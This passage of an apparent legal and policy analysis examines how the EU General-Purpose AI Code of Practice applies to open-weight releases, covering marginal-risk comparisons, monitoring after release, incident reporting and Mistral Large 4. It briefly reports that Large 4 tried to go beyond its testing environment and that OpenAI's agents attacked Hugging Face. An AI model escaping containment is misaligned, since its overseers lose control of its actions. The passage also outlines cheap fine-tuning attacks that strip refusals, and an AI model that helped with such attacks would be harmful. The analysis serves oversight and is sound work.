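A provider has to compare both models at their most dangerous, because a misuser can fine-tune either of them. If the provider fine-tunes only its own model, it will overstate how much its release adds, and if it fine-tunes only the competitor's, it will understate this. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, and concluded that it might marginally increase biological capabilities without substantially advancing the frontier.

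This premise is hardest to satisfy for the most capable open model, because no other open model matches it. Its provider can point to hosted models instead, so it matters how far open models lag behind them. Suppose open models take *L* months to match the best hosted models. A company that immediately publishes the weights of a new frontier model gives people unmonitored access to its abilities about *L* months earlier than they would otherwise get it. If the company waits that long, another will probably have published a similar model, and its own release will add much less.

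The gap differs from one ability to another. OpenAI published gpt-oss about four months after it launched o3. After special training, the open model roughly matched o3 in biology but remained behind it in cyber-attacks. General benchmarks could therefore overstate the gap for one risk and understate it for another. The RAND evaluations that Guerra describes suggest the gap may already be small in some areas relevant to biosecurity, but a provider still has to measure it for the risk in its own scenario.

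To count as a fair comparison, an existing model must be as easy to misuse as the new one. A hosted model usually fails this test because of its filters and account bans. Open models also differ in the hardware they need. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, which requires several expensive processors. A model with 20 billion parameters needs about 40 gigabytes and can run on a powerful desktop computer. If the smaller model is equally capable, releasing it makes misuse considerably easier, even though the capability is not new.

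**Lasting availability.** A hosted model is a poor baseline here too, because its provider can restrict or withdraw it, and a provider that has signed the Code may have to. Suppose a company publishes its model's weights because a competitor's chatbot already gives the same harmful help, and a month later the competitor stops its chatbot from giving it. Downloaded copies of the company's model are then the main source of that help. An open-weight model is a much more reliable baseline, because downloaded copies remain even if its developer withdraws it.

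Small increases can add up to a large one if each provider compares its model only with the latest release. In the invented biology example, tier 2 starts at 60. Suppose the best open model scores 50, and each new release exceeds the last by 2 points. The fifth release scores 60 and reaches the tier, although every provider can truthfully say that it added only 2 points. A comparison with a fixed tier would stop the fifth release, or an earlier one if the provider applies a safety margin, but a comparison with the previous model would stop none of them. Appendix 2 has a similar weakness, because a similarly safe model that completes its own assessment can become the reference for the next one. In the acceptance determination, the provider checks each model against the tiers, which prevents the worst of this build-up.

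A model that is no better than existing ones can still add risk. If two models each solve 40% of the difficult steps in a project and their successes are independent, someone who has both can solve 64% of the steps, since 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. If both fail on the same steps, the second adds nothing. Real models are trained on similar data and make many of the same mistakes, so the figure should be between 40% and 64%, and the misuser also has to recognise which answer is right. The effect is probably small for a tenth similar model, but a provider shouldn't assume that equal scores mean no added risk.

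The argument is strongest for a company that publishes a model somewhat weaker than existing open ones, with similar safeguards and hardware requirements. It is weak for a company that wants to publish the world's most capable open model, although that release most needs a justification.

### From little added risk to acceptable risk

A signatory that shows its release adds little risk also has to show that the risk is acceptable. The test in Measure 4.1 is whether the systemic risks *stemming from the model* are acceptable. On one reading, these include any harm people could do with the model, even if they could have used another model instead. On the other reading, harm that would have happened anyway doesn't stem from the model.

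The chapter gives each reading some support. Its examples of information to gather include the capabilities of other models on the market, and signatories would have little reason to gather this if it could never affect a risk estimate. On the other hand, Appendix 2 excludes a reference model if there are reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. It would be strange if a signatory could not use such a model to avoid an external evaluation but could use it to justify the release itself.

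The Code is probably best read as letting a signatory use existing models to estimate how much harm its release would cause, while still requiring it to apply its own criteria to the result. Suppose three open models already help untrained people make a pathogen. A fourth provider could argue that its model would lead to few additional attacks, but not that the risk must be acceptable because three other companies have taken it.

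### Clauses in companies' policies

Some signatories' published safety policies let them consider what others release. The three policies compared here differ in what triggers an adjustment and what the company must do when it makes one.

| Policy | When it applies | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires | Confirm the change rigorously, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer |
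| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Whenever Google assesses the remaining risk | Count the abilities of other public models as one factor | The internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable |

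OpenAI's clause was the strictest. It required OpenAI to remain more protective than the other developer, a condition that would have been especially hard for an open-weight release to meet because users can remove the safeguards from both models. Under Anthropic's clause, the company was to be candid about the danger and seek regulation, but it did not have to stay safer than its competitor. Google considers other models as a routine part of its assessment, without waiting for a special event.

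All three clauses have the same weakness if several companies adopt them. If one company lowers its safeguards, a second can lower its own in response, and a third can then cite both. Digital Magazin (2026) warns that such exceptions could lead to a race to the bottom, although it accepts that a company can hardly maintain stricter standards alone without losing market share. OpenAI's condition of remaining more protective slows this race but does not prevent it, because each company can remain slightly more protective than the last while standards fall for everyone.

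### The AI Office's position

The AI Office discussed these marginal-risk clauses with signatories on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories coordinate how to apply the Code. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the Office emphasised that signatories should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

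The accounts of the meeting differ somewhat on which providers the clauses cover. In the one just mentioned, the clauses cover providers that consider advancing their models' capabilities because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe systems. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* instead describes providers that consider changing their approach to safety for the same reason. Both accounts describe a response to competitors, not a general rule that providers may always release a model if a similar one is already on the market.

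Digital Magazin, which dates the AI Office's report on the meeting to 3 August, writes that a provider must document which competing model it relies on and which checks it will still carry out, and that the Office may reject this evidence. Neither of CADE's accounts mentions these requirements, so they may be the magazine's own interpretation of "appropriate safeguards". The magazine adds that the Office has not yet presented a final method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe.

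It is unclear how binding the Office's position is. The chapter's recitals require signatories to interpret the text in line with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act, but remarks at a meeting may not count as guidance. Still, a company that ignores what the Office told signatories directly will probably have to explain why.

The word "exceptional" matters most for open-weight releases, because companies often publish new weights and many of these models resemble earlier ones. A signatory that usually justified release by pointing to similar models already available would be using an exceptional argument routinely. The Office's remarks leave more room for a signatory that first shows its fully elicited model is acceptable under its own risk tiers, and then adds that similar models are available. That signatory doesn't need a marginal-risk clause, because the comparison only supports a conclusion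 it has already reached by other means.

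## Duties after the weights are public

After publishing a model's weights, a signatory must still monitor the model, update its Model Report and report serious incidents, although it can no longer see how most people use their copies. Only the security duties end with publication. The signatory and the AI Office may learn from this monitoring and reporting that a published model has become dangerous, but neither can reliably make the existing copies safe again.

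### Monitoring without usage logs

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to gather information about a model's abilities, tendencies and effects after release, so that they notice if its risk may no longer be acceptable. A company that hosts its model can search its logs for suspicious requests, but a publisher of open weights has no logs for the copies other people run. Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods. Signatories must take these into account but don't have to use every one. Eight of the methods, in the first six rows of this table, work without logs. The right-hand column is inferred from how each method works.

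| Method in Measure 3.5 | Use when the weights are public |
|---|---|
| User feedback, reporting channels and incident forms (three methods) | Work if people choose to report |
| Bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws | Work |
| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | Work, and are easier because anyone can run the model |
| Dialogues with affected groups | Work |
| Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Works, and may reveal altered copies |
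| Supporting independent research | Works, and researchers can examine the weights directly |
| Logging and analysing inputs and outputs | Works mainly on the signatory's own services |
| Collecting information on breaches of the model's use restrictions | Works only for breaches that come to light |
| Monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning | Largely irrelevant, since outsiders can see it |

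The monitoring methods that still work after release mostly reveal what people publish or report. If a hobbyist removes a model's refusals and uploads the result, the signatory can find it with a search. The signatory most needs to know about groups that modify a model in the same way to plan an attack, but a search won't find the model if they keep it on their own computers.

A signatory can still learn how some people use its model through hosted services, but these don't cover people who run the model privately. If the signatory runs a chatbot on its own model, Measure 3.5 requires it to monitor the model there too. It could also ask cloud companies that host the model to share what they learn about misuse, and the chapter's recitals mention such agreements.

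It is also unclear when monitoring may stop. The glossary ends it at the model's "retirement" from being made available on the market. Retiring a hosted model ends its use, but a company could delete its upload of an open-weight model and claim to have retired it while thousands of copies are still running. In its guidelines, the European Commission counts use as part of a model's lifecycle and expects providers to assess and mitigate risk throughout it. A signatory that stopped monitoring when it deleted its upload would therefore be taking a legal risk.

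According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, and one set covered external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it isn't publicly known whether any of them publish weights.

### Access for independent evaluators

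Under the same measure, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chains of thought (the reasoning text that some models generate before they answer), and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights can satisfy the first two requirements, because anyone who runs the model can read its reasoning.

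Publishing the weights may not satisfy the third requirement, which is to give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. If the company has a helpful-only version but publishes only the version that refuses, evaluators still lack the helpful-only one. They could fine-tune the published model to remove its refusals, but the result may differ from the company's own helpful-only version. The company can give evaluators that version through a private interface instead of publishing it.

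A free download is also of little use to evaluators who can't afford the hardware to run it. A small university group evaluating a very large model might get more from free use of a hosted copy. Measure 3.5 requires access to be adequate as well as free, so a signatory that relies on publishing the weights should probably check that its evaluators can run the model.

### Model Report updates

Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Examples include further training, access to new tools, new uses of the model, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. The measure does not require the signatory to have caused the change, so someone else's improvement to an open-weight model can trigger an update.

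The deadline for the assessment and the update depends on who changes the model. If the signatory changes it, it must complete both before offering the new version. If somebody else changes a downloaded copy, the signatory must complete them within a reasonable time after it finds out. It must then send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, unless the Office lets it deliver an interim report first.

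For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also provide an update at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. The chapter uses "affordances" for what a model's surroundings allow it to do, including the tools and computing power available to it. New software can let a published model do more even though its file stays the same, so an unchanged file is not enough to justify skipping the update. Once the company releases a stronger model, the older one may drop out of the six-monthly cycle even if many people still use it, but the duty to respond to new evidence continues.

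### Incident reports

ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* gives the recital behind the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. It covers incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, so a stranger's use of a downloaded copy can count. Commitment 9 of the Code sets the deadlines for an initial report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
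| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber-attack or the theft of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Barring exceptional circumstances, the deadlines apply even when the signatory only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. They run from the day it becomes aware of that involvement, which may be long after the harm. Suppose somebody uses a downloaded model to break into a logistics company on 1 March, the police find the model on a suspect's computer in May, and the signatory reads about it in a newspaper on 3 June. The signatory has until 8 June to report, more than three months after the attack. A company hosting the same model might have seen the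 attacker's requests on 1 March.

Commitment 9 requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases as well as their own records. They must also tell users and downstream companies about any direct reporting channels. For an open-weight model, the obvious place to do this is the weights' download page.

The initial report on a serious incident covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the planned response, as far as the signatory knows them. A later report must explain the root cause, including the inputs people gave the model. If the incident involved a private copy of the model, the signatory may never obtain those inputs. It can record that they are missing, but the AI Office will learn less about how the safeguards failed. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving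 general-purpose AI models* notes that the Commission issued a standard form on 4 November 2025.

The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A hosted provider can block the method an attacker used, but an open-weight provider can't block it in existing copies and would have to rely on measures such as helping likely victims defend themselves. The glossary doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough to resolve an incident.

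Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but may not require one for future incidents. OpenAI ran those agents itself, but when a stranger runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, even an incident that clearly must be reported may go unreported because nobody connects it to the model.

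### The end of the security duties

The security duties under Commitment 6 should end only for the version the company has published. Stealing an unpublished version, like the one OpenAI trained to excel at biology, would spare someone planning misuse much of the work of making one, even though the ordinary gpt-oss weights are free. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity and doesn't mention publication, although the recital calls for protection throughout the lifecycle only "if appropriate". A company should at least keep its download page secure, because an intruder who replaced the file could pass a tampered model to everyone who downloads it afterwards.

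### Why withdrawal does less for open weights

The remedies in Measure 4.2, such as withdrawal, recall and a changed licence, work best while the company controls access to the model. Deleting an open-weight model from its official page stops only people who have no copy and can't find one elsewhere. Many licences allow redistribution, so other sites may already offer the file lawfully. Changing the licence does even less, because somebody planning a biological attack will ignore the terms. The Apache licence also grants its copyright permissions irrevocably, so new terms would bind only people who take a later version under them.

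Withdrawing an open-weight model works better against accidents than against deliberate misuse. If the model is found to delete files when it runs as an agent, most companies will willingly replace it once the developer warns them. But a warning that the model is good at designing pathogens may prompt people who want to misuse it to keep their copies, even as it helps careful users.

The Commission's powers have the same limit. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that it can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. But under the guidelines, the Commission requests such measures from providers. It could order a provider to take down its upload, but the provider would have no technical means of disabling the copies on other people's computers.

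### A model found dangerous six months later

Measure 4.2 also covers risks that can be expected to become unacceptable soon. An open-weight provider can do little about these risks after it publishes the weights, so it has to consider them beforehand.

The invented biology model with filtered training data scored 48, including its safety margin. If better software and fine-tuning data add 2 points a month, the model reaches 60 after six months and enters tier 2, which has a 10% limit on successful misuse.

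If the company hosts the model, it can add filters and bring the success rate back below the limit. If it has published the weights, it must reassess the model and update its Model Report. It can also delete its upload, warn users and help hospitals prepare. But copies that others have already downloaded still score 60, and their score will keep rising if the tools continue to improve.

The two providers therefore need to plan over different periods. If the hosted provider needs a month to respond, it has to allow for 2 extra points, which brings the model to 50. The open-weight provider has only 12 points to spare, so if it wants the model to stay below tier 2 for two years, improvements would have to average less than half a point a month.

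Whether the company broke the Code depends on what it could have foreseen. If similar models had gained about 2 points a month over the previous year, it should have expected this one to reach tier 2. If the gain came from a single invention nobody anticipated, the company may have followed the Code, but the copies are just as dangerous.

The Code does not define "soon", but six months plausibly counts, because the chapter elsewhere requires signatories to consider how they expect their models to be developed and used over the next 12 months. For later improvements, the safety margin matters more, because Measure 4.1 sets no end date for the capability gains the margin must cover.

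The duty covers only what is reasonably foreseeable, and better tools can also help defenders. Both points respond to an objection a provider could raise, that tools always improve and so a strict reading would rule out almost any open release. Before releasing the weights, the provider can host the model and measure how quickly outsiders improve it. A few months of data would show whether a gain of 2 points a month is realistic, but they wouldn't support a forecast for several years.

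### Who answers for a modified model?

A person who removes a model's safeguards usually does not become its provider, because the Commission sets the threshold for that at a third of the original training compute. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications of any kind currently reach this threshold. Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) page gives 18 July 2025. The later date is probably an error rather than a sign that the threshold was revised.

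The attacks described earlier fall far below the threshold. One attack broke the refusals of Llama 3 70B with 64 harmful examples. If each had 1,000 tokens and the attacker trained the model on them ten times, the total would come to 640,000 tokens. The threshold for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens is nearly 8 million times as high. Even the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* would have had to be about 600 times longer to reach the threshold.

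A rich attacker could cross the threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP. That much compute would take about 2.3 million hours on a processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At an assumed $2 an hour, this would cost roughly $4.6 million, which is within the seven-figure budget that OpenAI imagined for its worst-case attacker. However, an attacker can remove a model's refusals for less than that.

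According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the threshold applies only to outsiders, not to the original provider's own later training. The Commission decides who made a change partly by looking at who controls the weights. A customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's hosted service may therefore not count as the modifier, while someone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy normally would.

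If an outside developer modifies a systemic-risk model enough to cross the threshold for becoming a provider, the law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The new provider must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55. The Commission limits the new provider's documentation duties to the changes that provider made.

The European Commission's texts differ in emphasis on modifications below the threshold. In the guidelines, the threshold is only an indication that a change is significant. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the compute. The guidelines do not rule out treating someone who removes a dangerous model's safeguards as its provider, but the answers suggest that the Commission does not plan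 to do so routinely.

Even then, the person would have to supply the model in the course of a commercial activity. This probably excludes someone who posts an altered copy anonymously as a hobby, and certainly excludes someone who keeps one for a private attack. Other laws may punish the attack, and the guidelines do not cover liability for damage. Under Chapter V of the AI Act, usually only the original provider will have a duty to assess and mitigate the systemic risk from these copies.

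## What signing the Code gives a provider

The original provider of an open-weight model usually carries the Article 55 duties alone, and it must be able to show the AI Office that it has met them. Signing the Code gives it a recognised way to do so. Signing does not make a release lawful or prevent the Commission from finding an infringement.

### Reliance is weaker than a presumption

Article 53(4) allows a provider to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with its Article 53 duties until a harmonised standard is published. Article 55(2) does the same for the safety duties. A signatory can therefore offer its adherence to the Code as evidence for the AI Office to weigh. The Code acknowledges in its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

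Both articles reserve the presumption of conformity for providers that comply with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Such a provider is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to rebut the presumption. Signing the Code does not give a provider this presumption, although it is commonly claimed to.

Suppose a company tests its model by fine-tuning it for a month, finds that it stays below the first dangerous tier, and publishes the weights, but the AI Office thinks a month was too short. If the company had followed a harmonised standard that prescribed one month, the Office would have to overcome the presumption that the company complied. The Code creates no such presumption, so the Office can conclude that the company's evidence is weak because its testers did not match the misusers in the risk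 scenario.

The confusion probably arises because the Code does a similar job to a harmonised standard for now. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes it as a bridge until harmonised standards for these models exist, and none appears to have been published yet. It is not entirely clear what happens to the Code when one is. The paragraphs that let providers rely on a code do so only "until" a standard is published, but they also mention adherence to an approved code alongside compliance with a standard.

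A provider that breaches the Code does not automatically infringe the AI Act. Article 101 provides for fines when a provider infringes the Act, withholds information or access, or ignores a measure the Commission has requested, but not for a breach of the Code as such. A signatory that sends its Model Report a week late has weakened its evidence of compliance, but the Commission would still have to show which duty in the Act it failed to meet.

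### The adequacy assessment

A provider can rely on the Code because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, concluded in August 2025 that it adequately covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. As adopted in 2024, Article 56 also allowed the Commission to approve a code through a formal implementing act, which would give it general validity in the Union. An adequacy assessment is less formal, but the Commission treats it as enough for providers to use the Code.

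The assessment covers the text of the Code and does not approve any company's Framework, risk tiers or models, so a signatory can't cite it as proof that a particular open release is safe. But the assessment would make it hard for the AI Office to claim that the Code's procedure is the wrong way to meet Article 55. The Office would have to argue that the company followed the procedure badly, for example by setting its tiers too high or testing only the version of the model that refuses harmful requests.

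### Which benefits remain in December 2026

When the European Commission invited providers to sign the Code in 2025, it promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to it, and the guidelines repeat this promise. A signatory therefore knows in advance which documents the AI Office will ask for and what they should contain. The Office can also check the signatory against the detailed commitments in its own Framework.

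The Commission said that until 2 August 2026 the AI Office would treat signatories that had not fully implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, not as having broken the Code. The Office also offered to work closely with signatories so that their models could reach the EU market without delay. The leniency gave signatories only a limited advantage, because the Commission could not fine any provider before that date, whether or not it had signed.

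| Benefit | Basis | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on the Code to demonstrate compliance | Articles 53(4) and 55(2) | Remains |
| Supervision focused on adherence to the Code | Commission guidelines | Remains |
| Good-faith treatment of incomplete implementation | Commission's answers to frequently asked questions | Ended on 2 August 2026 |
| Close cooperation to avoid delays in releasing models | Same answers | Promised only for the first year |
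| Commitments taken into account in fines | Article 101 | Remains, and has mattered in practice only since 2 August 2026 |

The lenient year was also less useful to open-weight providers, because they could not add safeguards to copies already downloaded. If a company published weights in December 2025, it could only complete its paperwork for those copies by August 2026, while a company that launched a hosted model that same month could add missing safeguards.

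Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a provider with turnover below €500 million, and €60 million for one with turnover of €2 billion. The Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets the amount, and the guidelines describe them as a possible mitigating factor. Neither text specifies a reduction, so a provider can't calculate how much signing would reduce a fine.

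### Signing one chapter, and help for smaller companies

A company can sign only some chapters of the Code. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to the European Commission, it must therefore demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by other adequate means. A provider that signed only the Transparency and Copyright chapters could use the Code for its documentation and copyright policy, but would need its own case for why the systemic risks of publishing its weights are adequately mitigated.

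The Code also offers some help to small and medium-sized companies and to small mid-caps, which in EU policy are somewhat larger firms with fewer than 750 employees. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that these companies may ask the AI Office for help monitoring a model after release, which could help them look for altered copies of its weights. The recital on simpler compliance for smaller companies may also justify a shorter Framework or a smaller testing team. It would be hard to justify accepting a higher risk on the same basis, because a downloaded model is no less dangerous when a small company has made it.

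### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories can also take part in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the Taskforce's announcement to 2 February 2026 and gives its aim as the coherent application of the Code. When members discussed marginal-risk clauses in July, for example, companies could hear how the regulator read a disputed question and give their own view before any of them had to defend a release.

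The Taskforce cannot change the Act or the Code, and an informal understanding reached there would not bind a court. Its members share a commercial interest in lenient readings, but the regulator chairs the Taskforce, which limits how far they can pursue that interest.

Much of the Code still needs this kind of interpretation. On 28 October 2026, the EU's Publications Office published the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The report provides a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Open-weight providers would benefit at least as much from a similar report on the meaning of "sufficiently robust" in Measure 5.1.

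### Signatories that publish weights

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list of September 2026 has 21 full signatories, plus xAI. It gives no reason for the lower number and does not record which companies publish weights. The companies' own releases show that at least these do:

| Signatory | Example of a model or family with public weights |
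|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 3 and Large 4 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss |
| Google | Gemma |
| Microsoft | Phi |
| IBM | Granite |
| Cohere | Command A |
| Aleph Alpha | Pharia |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX.1, which generates images |
| ServiceNow | Apriel |
| Almawave | Velvet |
| LINAGORA | Lucie |
| Pleias | Pleias 1.0 |
| WRITER | Palmyra-Med |
| xAI (Safety and Security chapter only) | Grok-1 |

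Some of these models have licences that would fail the Commission's open-source test. Many are also too small to fall under the Safety and Security chapter. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixteenth of the threshold for systemic risk. A company can therefore sign the Code and publish open-weight models without ever having had to determine whether the systemic risk from one of them was acceptable.

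### Mistral as a test case

Mistral AI, a French company, is the clearest case of a signatory whose main business includes publishing the weights of its largest models. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. On 6 October 2026 it offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its own interface and announced that it would publish the weights on 27 October. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company published them on 29 October.

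Little public evidence shows what Mistral's Framework requires before an open release. A December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral among the companies that had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges from the 2024 Seoul summit, but had not yet published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, still urged the company to publish one. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, ranked Mistral last of nine companies and gave it an F for safety frameworks.

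That grade measures what the company has disclosed and does not prove that it has broken the Code. The Code does not require every signatory to publish even a summary of its Framework. Mistral also did not answer the institute's questionnaire, according to the institute's president in Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*.

Mistral told the news agency AFP that it complies with the AI Act and that the ranking penalises open-weight models, because the companies that deploy them can build the safety controls their own situation requires. The complaint has some basis, since one of the index's indicators is how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, which is much harder once the weights are public. But three Chinese companies that also publish many open-weight models ranked above Mistral. Measure 5.1 also covers fine-tuning attacks, and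 the filters a bank adds to its own copy of a model do not restrict someone else who downloads the same model to attack the bank.

Mistral's documents do not show whether Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk, according to news.at, but its size suggests that it could. The model card lists about 52 billion parameters used per token. At six operations per parameter and token, pre-training would pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 32 trillion tokens. Pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens, the number Reflection used for Beam, would reach about three quarters of the threshold. Later training also counts, and ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* quotes Mistral as saying during the preview that a reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts at tasks, was still under way.

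Mistral has not always published the figures needed to settle such questions. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* found no information on the compute used to train an earlier model, Mistral Medium 3. Mistral disclosed that it used 3,000 Nvidia H200 processors to train Large 3. If each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would have needed about 96 days to reach the threshold, but the number of processors alone is not enough to work out how long they ran.

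Neither news.at nor CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* mentions a Model Report summary in its account of the release. This is weak evidence that there was none, since general news reports could easily leave it out. Even if Mistral published no summary, it may have complied in full. Large 4 may be outside the systemic-risk class, it may qualify as similarly safe or safer than a reference model, or Mistral may have sent the AI Office a full report and concluded that a public summary was unnecessary. It is also possible that Mistral should have published a summary and didn't, and an outsider can't tell which of these cases applies.

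Mistral does publish some documents that the Act requires. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) evaluates the public summary of training content for one of the company's smallest models. Mistral last updated the summary on 31 July 2026. The summary, which Article 53 requires, has no bearing on whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable.

Parts of Mistral's release process for Large 4 resemble what the Code recommends. Mistral kept the model on its own servers for just over three weeks. According to CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model*, Mistral planned to give some cybersecurity experts and state authorities a version with fewer safety barriers during that time. That version is closer than the ordinary one to what someone could make from the published weights for misuse. Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, also disclosed that the model had tried to go beyond its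 testing environment and that software had contained the attempts. If Large 4 has systemic risk, the analysis of loss of control in its Model Report should cover these attempts.

Other parts are harder to reconcile with a strict reading. Mistral announced the publication date on the first day of the preview, before the outside tests were complete. A company may set a target date, but Measure 4.2 requires it to be willing to miss that date if the tests go badly. The released version was also an upgrade of the preview version. If the extra training made it more capable, results from the earlier version would understate its risk, and Mistral would have needed to repeat the tests on the final weights.

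Mistral's public case for the safety of Large 4 relies partly on refusals. The company reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyber-attacks, the highest rate it has measured among open models. It also reports that the model solves 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while some closed models score near zero because they refuse. The Cybench result matters more for the acceptance test, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals and leave the skill. Mistral argues that defenders need this skill to prove that a flaw is real. That may well be true, but the Code would require the company to show that the benefit to defenders lowers the overall risk.

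Mistral also offers safeguards outside the model's weights, including a guard model with 3 billion parameters that scores prompts and answers for safety and runs on a single processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. A company running Large 4 could add this filter at little cost, but someone planning an attack would leave it out. Stock acknowledged to CNA that once the model is released, "it's impossible to contain access".

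Large 4 probably does not qualify for the open-source exemption, because anyone who wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence, a condition the Commission's guidelines rule out. Mistral therefore owes the AI Office technical documentation on Large 4 even if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold.

### If the open release fails the acceptance test

In the invented biology example, 73% of misuse attempts on the open-weight version succeeded, including the safety margin, compared with the provider's own limit of 10%. If the provider has signed the Code, Measure 4.2 forbids it to publish those weights. If it publishes them anyway, having signed gives it very little benefit and may make its position worse.

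The provider could no longer rely on the Code to show compliance, because it did not follow the Code on the relevant point. It could argue that it met Article 55 by other means, but it would have to explain why the AI Office should consider a risk adequately mitigated when that risk is unacceptable under the provider's own Framework. A provider that has not signed must also mitigate systemic risk, but it may not have given the regulator such a clear statement against itself.

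The signature might not reduce the fine either. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments into account, but a broken commitment is hardly a mitigating factor. The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. If the Model Report records a failed test and the provider releases the model anyway, the report would be strong evidence that the provider acted knowingly. Leaving the result out would create a separate problem, since Article 101 also allows fines for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request.

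Signing helps much more when the provider honestly concluded that the risk was acceptable and the AI Office later disagrees. Suppose the provider estimated that 3% of misusers would have an unsafeguarded copy, explained why and had outsiders check its reasoning, but was wrong. It can show that it followed a procedure the Commission has found adequate, which should count against a finding of negligence and towards a lower fine. This protects the provider from some consequences of a reasonable mistake, but people can still misuse the published weights.

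The Code also helps a provider that discovers the failure before it publishes the weights, because the provider can still discuss alternatives to open release with the AI Office. A company determined to publish the weights regardless of its test results has little to gain from signing.

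## What an open-weight provider that has not signed must show

A company that publishes a frontier model's weights without signing the Code has the same duties under Article 55 as a signatory, but it cannot show compliance, as a signatory can, by pointing to a procedure that the Commission has already found adequate. It has to explain its own procedure and persuade the Commission that it works.

### Alternative adequate means

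Article 55(2) requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The Act does not define "adequate". According to the European Commission, the provider must argue that its means are adequate, so listing them is not enough.

The European Commission's guidelines (2025) ask non-signatories to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these meet the Act, for example through a gap analysis against the Code. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office knows less about how they work. The law firm commentary *A Look Back At The Controversial Publication* (UGGC Avocats) describes this as stricter control. The legal standard is the same as for signatories, but the Office is likely to check non-signatories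 more often.

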